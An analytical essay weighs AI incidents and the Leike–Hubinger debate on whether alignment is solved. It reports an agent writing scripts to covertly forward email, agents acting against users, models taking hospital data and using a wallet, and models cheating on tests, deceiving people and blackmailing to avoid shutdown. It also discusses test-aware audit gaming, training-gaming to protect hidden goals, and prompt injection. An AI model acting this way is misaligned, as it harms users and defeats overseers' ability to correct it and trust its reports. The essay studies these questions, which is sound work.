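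Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI disclosed the case on 18 November 2026. At first, this looks like a purely technical failure. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

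If that is right, disagreement had an indirect role, and the case was a technical side effect of defending against a conflict. Nobody wanted the scripts, but developers train models against prompt injection because some people want to turn other people's agents against them. If all humans had the same values, there would be no such attackers and hardly any need for this training. Many other safety measures exist for the same reason, so full agreement might prevent some accidents by making those measures unnecessary.

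### How much the record can show

In six of the nine cases, nobody wanted what the system did. That proportion is weak evidence about failures in general, because companies and researchers choose which cases to report, and their definitions often exclude conflicts between people. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 public incidents, which covers harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend. The Decoder reports that METR's review of AI agents inside four large companies, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The espionage campaign could not appear on either list because the people operating Claude intended the harm, so neither list can be used to estimate how common such campaigns are.

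Companies also disclose cases late and incompletely. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. According to Reuters, the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing.

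Outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face case. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also says that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The number of cases doesn't measure harm. The agent that wrote email scripts but never ran them takes up one row of the table, and so does a campaign against about thirty organisations. Both are hard to compare with an update that flatters many millions of people a little.

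All nine cases also happened while companies were competing, so they can't show how many failures careful developers would have under full agreement. Rivalry makes people rush, which can contribute to failures nobody wanted. For example, OpenAI tightened its restrictions on internet access after the Hugging Face incident, and it might have done so earlier under less pressure. But OpenAI also says that one of its teams noticed warning signs in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what was going on. Colleagues can easily fail to pass on information like that even when they want the same thing.

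### Whether the technical problem is shrinking

These failures would be weaker evidence that alignment is hard if developers were quickly learning to prevent them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes the best case that this is happening. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that he has never been more optimistic about alignment and that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

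Leike relies partly on automated audits, the source of misalignment ratings that Anthropic publishes in its system cards, the documents describing a new model's abilities and risks. They work as follows:

1. A researcher gives an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web.
2. The auditing model tries to get the model under test to misbehave.
3. A separate model reads the resulting conversation and scores it.

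By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from that May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best one available.

A model might get good ratings only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this by examining its models' internals. For Opus 4.5, it found and removed training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and behaved better, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He says he can't vouch for other companies' models. The ratings also depend on an AI judge and cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody has thought to look for.

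Leike's other evidence is that simple repairs have worked. In early 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests, deceived people, and in experiments were mostly willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues. Anthropic then added some training examples aimed at behaviour like the blackmail, and the measured rate of that behaviour has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. Leike now says his memo "didn't age well".

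He does not claim that the same methods will work on systems whose actions people can't understand. He calls aligning such systems the hard problem and says it remains unsolved. He plans to build a model as good as human researchers at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, and then let it work on the hard problem. The automated researchers of Chen and colleagues are a modest step in this direction.

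One reader worried that automated researchers could all make the same subtle error without anyone noticing, a concern similar to that of Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues. The reader added that every part of research involves small judgements, even choosing which results to plot, so people could not check them all. Shared values would not reduce the number of judgements to check.

Leike doesn't say what would change his mind, but his essay gives a good idea. High rates of misbehaviour worried him in early 2025, and falling rates reassured him. He should become less optimistic if larger-scale reinforcement learning produced misbehaviour that simple fixes couldn't remove, or if models turned out to be passing audits mainly because they recognised they were being audited.

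Evan Hubinger, another researcher at Anthropic, interprets much of the same evidence differently in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He agrees that current models are mostly quite well aligned, but he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge it. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because their bad reasons appeared openly in their output.

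In early 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three processes would turn out to be a catastrophic problem.

| Possible source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | What he thought by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character from among those the model can imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
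| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world rewards seeking resources and power | 20–25% | Developers have hardly begun this kind of training |

He worries most about the long tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business for a year and rewards it for profit. The training would favour models that seek money and influence. A model that develops its own long-term goals also has a reason to behave well during training, because the developer might otherwise change those goals. It would then score well whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct those goals.

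Hubinger's case therefore rests on a theory about a kind of training that developers have not yet done much of. He lowered his estimate of the risk from pre-training when larger models did not become misaligned that way. By the same reasoning, he should worry less if models were trained extensively on long tasks and stayed honest, and if researchers could confirm this by looking inside them. Good behaviour alone would not reassure him, because he expects a capable misaligned model to behave well too.

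The two researchers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think that today's models are fairly well aligned and that nobody knows how to oversee systems much more capable than people. They differ mainly on how much we can infer about future systems from the successes so far.

The incidents of summer 2026, which came after both essays, count somewhat against each. GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its limits less reliably than the model before it, so newer models do not always behave better. If OpenAI is right about the email scripts, a repair for one problem created another, which makes simple repairs look less dependable than Leike suggests. The models that took the hospital data and used the wallet did write down their doubts, as Hubinger would have expected. But all four cases that OpenAI disclosed that week dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September,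 so even misbehaviour that is easy to recognise can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads the record.

These incidents don't refute Leike, however. His evidence was about finished, released models, mostly Anthropic's, while several of the incidents involved OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI also found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in time, which is how testing should work.

Neither researcher traces the technical problem to disagreement between people, but how dangerous it is may depend on how well people cooperate. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. That figure is a personal judgement, but if he is roughly right, full agreement would considerably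 reduce the danger without solving the technical problem.

Technical progress could also make disagreement more important. Leike notes that methods that easily improve a model's behaviour can just as easily worsen it, and that making an equally capable evil version of Claude would be fairly easy. The spies of 2025 had to deceive a model that was supposed to refuse them. If alignment becomes as easy as Leike hopes, a similar group that could train its own model could build one that served its aims without being deceived.
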